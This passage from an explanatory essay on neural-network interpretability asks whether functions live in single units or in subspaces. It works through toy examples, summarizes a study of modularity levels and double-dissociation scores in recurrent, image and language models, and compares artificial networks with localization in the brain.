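A researcher who has found one faithful circuit can say that it is sufficient under a particular test, but needs more evidence to call it the only circuit for the task, because components outside it may also take part in the behaviour. This matters most to someone who wants to remove a behaviour, since deleting one mechanism may leave another that still produces it. Looking for a smaller circuit won't solve the problem if the model contains several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions instead. In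 the toy network, that would mean disabling units 1 and 2 together and checking regular plurals.

### Functions in combinations of units

Two functions can use the same units and still be separable. In another version of the toy network, $n$ is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and $t$ is 1 for past and −1 for present. Unit 1 holds $n + t$, unit 2 holds $n - t$, and unit 3 holds something unrelated. Later layers recover grammatical number from the sum of the first two units, $2n$, and tense from their difference, $2t$.

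| Set to zero | Number correct | Tense correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Unit 2 | 75% | 75% |
| The sum of units 1 and 2 | 50% | 100% |
| The difference between units 1 and 2 | 100% | 50% |

Disabling either unit harms both functions equally. To remove only the sum, a researcher subtracts $n$ from both units, which leaves $t$ and $-t$, so the tense remains and the number is gone. The last two rows show a perfect double dissociation, although neither unit is dedicated to one function.

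Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for this kind of separation in real networks. They define three levels of modularity, each of which includes the one before:

- At the *unit level*, separate functions use separate units.
- At the *orthogonal level*, the functions separate after a rotation, which replaces the units with perpendicular combinations of them, as in the example.
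- At the *linear level*, they separate after any reversible linear transformation, within a limit on how much it can stretch the activations. This covers cases where the two functions' directions aren't perpendicular. If unit 1 held $n + t$ and unit 2 held only $t$, subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 would recover the number.

Their clearest evidence comes from recurrent networks, which update the same units repeatedly over time. Each network had 256 units and learned 11 tasks from neuroscience, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli.

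To find a subspace for each of these two tasks, Saha and colleagues trained a matrix that converts the 256 activations into 256 combinations of them. They divided the combinations into one block per task and a remainder, and trained the matrix so that a simple readout could perform each task from its own block. To ablate a subspace, they converted the activations at every time step, set its block to zero, converted the result back, and let the network continue.

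They score a double dissociation by taking the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy and subtracting the larger of the two unintended ones. If disabling the blocks costs their own tasks 60 and 50 points and the other task 10 and 5, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Negative scores count as zero. The results depended on the activation function, the formula that turns a unit's total input into its activation:

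| Level | Networks using softplus | Networks using tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Any allowed linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, a researcher who tested only units would have found nothing. Searching for a better assignment of units raised the score to only 0.08.

### Could the transformation create the separation?

Saha and colleagues tested whether a matrix with 65,536 adjustable numbers is flexible enough to separate any two functions, using networks that judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The trained transformations scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.01 for transformations trained on shuffled answers and 0.0009 for random ones with the same amount of stretching. The method also failed, as it should, on pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, where the best score was about 0.05. A localizer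 that takes the top 1% of units cannot fail in this way, because it always selects some units.

The motion and colour networks also show that information can be readable without mattering to performance. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion well, accounting for 77% of the variation, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a trained block of 15 combinations lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and barely affected colour.

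The evidence for image and language models is weaker. The paper's abstract describes ablation in these models too, but the researchers looked up nearest neighbours instead. For example, the images closest to a given image in a style subspace should share its style. In one image model, neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share the style as neighbours in the content subspace, compared with 1.1 times when the researchers could only reorder units. Subspaces for grammar and meaning showed a similar pattern in language models. These results show that the information can be separated, but they don't establish that the models use it separately.

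Some representations can't be separated this way. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. For example, two units can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at 1, a readout for either of the others gives −0.5, and a later layer can ignore negative values. This works well when few features are active at once. But removing one feature's direction weakens the signal for each of the others by a quarter. No rotation can fix this, because two dimensions have only two independent directions for the three features.

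### Does this rescue localization?

If disabling one subspace impairs a network's handling of grammatical number but not tense, and disabling another does the reverse, researchers can change either function separately. This separate control is the part of localization that matters most for intervening on a network, and subspaces preserve it. In a transformer's residual stream, there is also no strong reason to prefer single units to subspaces, because later layers take weighted combinations of units as input.

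But locating a function in a subspace differs from locating it in a group of units, because a subspace is a set of combinations that often involve every unit. Nobody can outline it or count the units that belong to it. A localizer that ranks units one at a time would miss number and tense in the example. When the researcher uses signed activations and balances tense, units 1 and 2 both respond more to plural than to singular sentences, but by the same amount, and both also respond to tense.

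A function's location may also depend on which other function it is compared with. Saha and colleagues find two subspaces at a time by training them for two chosen functions, and leave open how to extend this to more. A subspace for number that is separate from the one for tense may not be separate from the one for word meaning. They also report that the remaining space can contain information relevant to both tasks, so a function's subspace may not contain everything relevant to it. Since there are endless combinations of units to choose from, controls such as shuffled answers are even more important than when selecting individual units.

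I think the result supports modularity more than localization. The functions are separable, but they don't each occupy their own region of the network the way face processing has its own area in the brain.

### Why cortex has places

In the brain, spatial constraints favour grouping neurons by function. Saha and colleagues note that dedicated neurons reduce the amount of wiring needed, because later circuits need to connect only to the neurons that serve the function they use. Brain damage can be informative because neighbouring neurons do similar work, so a small injury can take away one ability and spare others.

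A standard artificial network has no such pressure, because a connection between distant units takes no more resources than any other. Some brain functions may also be separable only by looking at combinations of neurons. Researchers have searched the language network for voxels that respond to grammar but not to word meaning, or the reverse, and have found no reliable division. Saha and colleagues suggest that the two might separate at another level of description, which a voxel-by-voxel search could not detect.

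Networks can also be designed to keep functions in separate places. Hanna and colleagues describe a proposal by Mahowald and colleagues (2024) that language models might reason better if their formal and functional abilities were as separate as they are in the brain. Designers could build this separation into the architecture, for instance with modules that handle different inputs, or hope that it emerges in training. Hanna and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary training produces some separation in what circuits can do, but no unified region for language.

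Another approach is to lay the units out in space, as in Topo-Omni. This makes a function easier to find and disable, but the patch of units found may not be the only mechanism for that function. Researchers would still need to disable the patch and check whether other parts of the network can perform the function.
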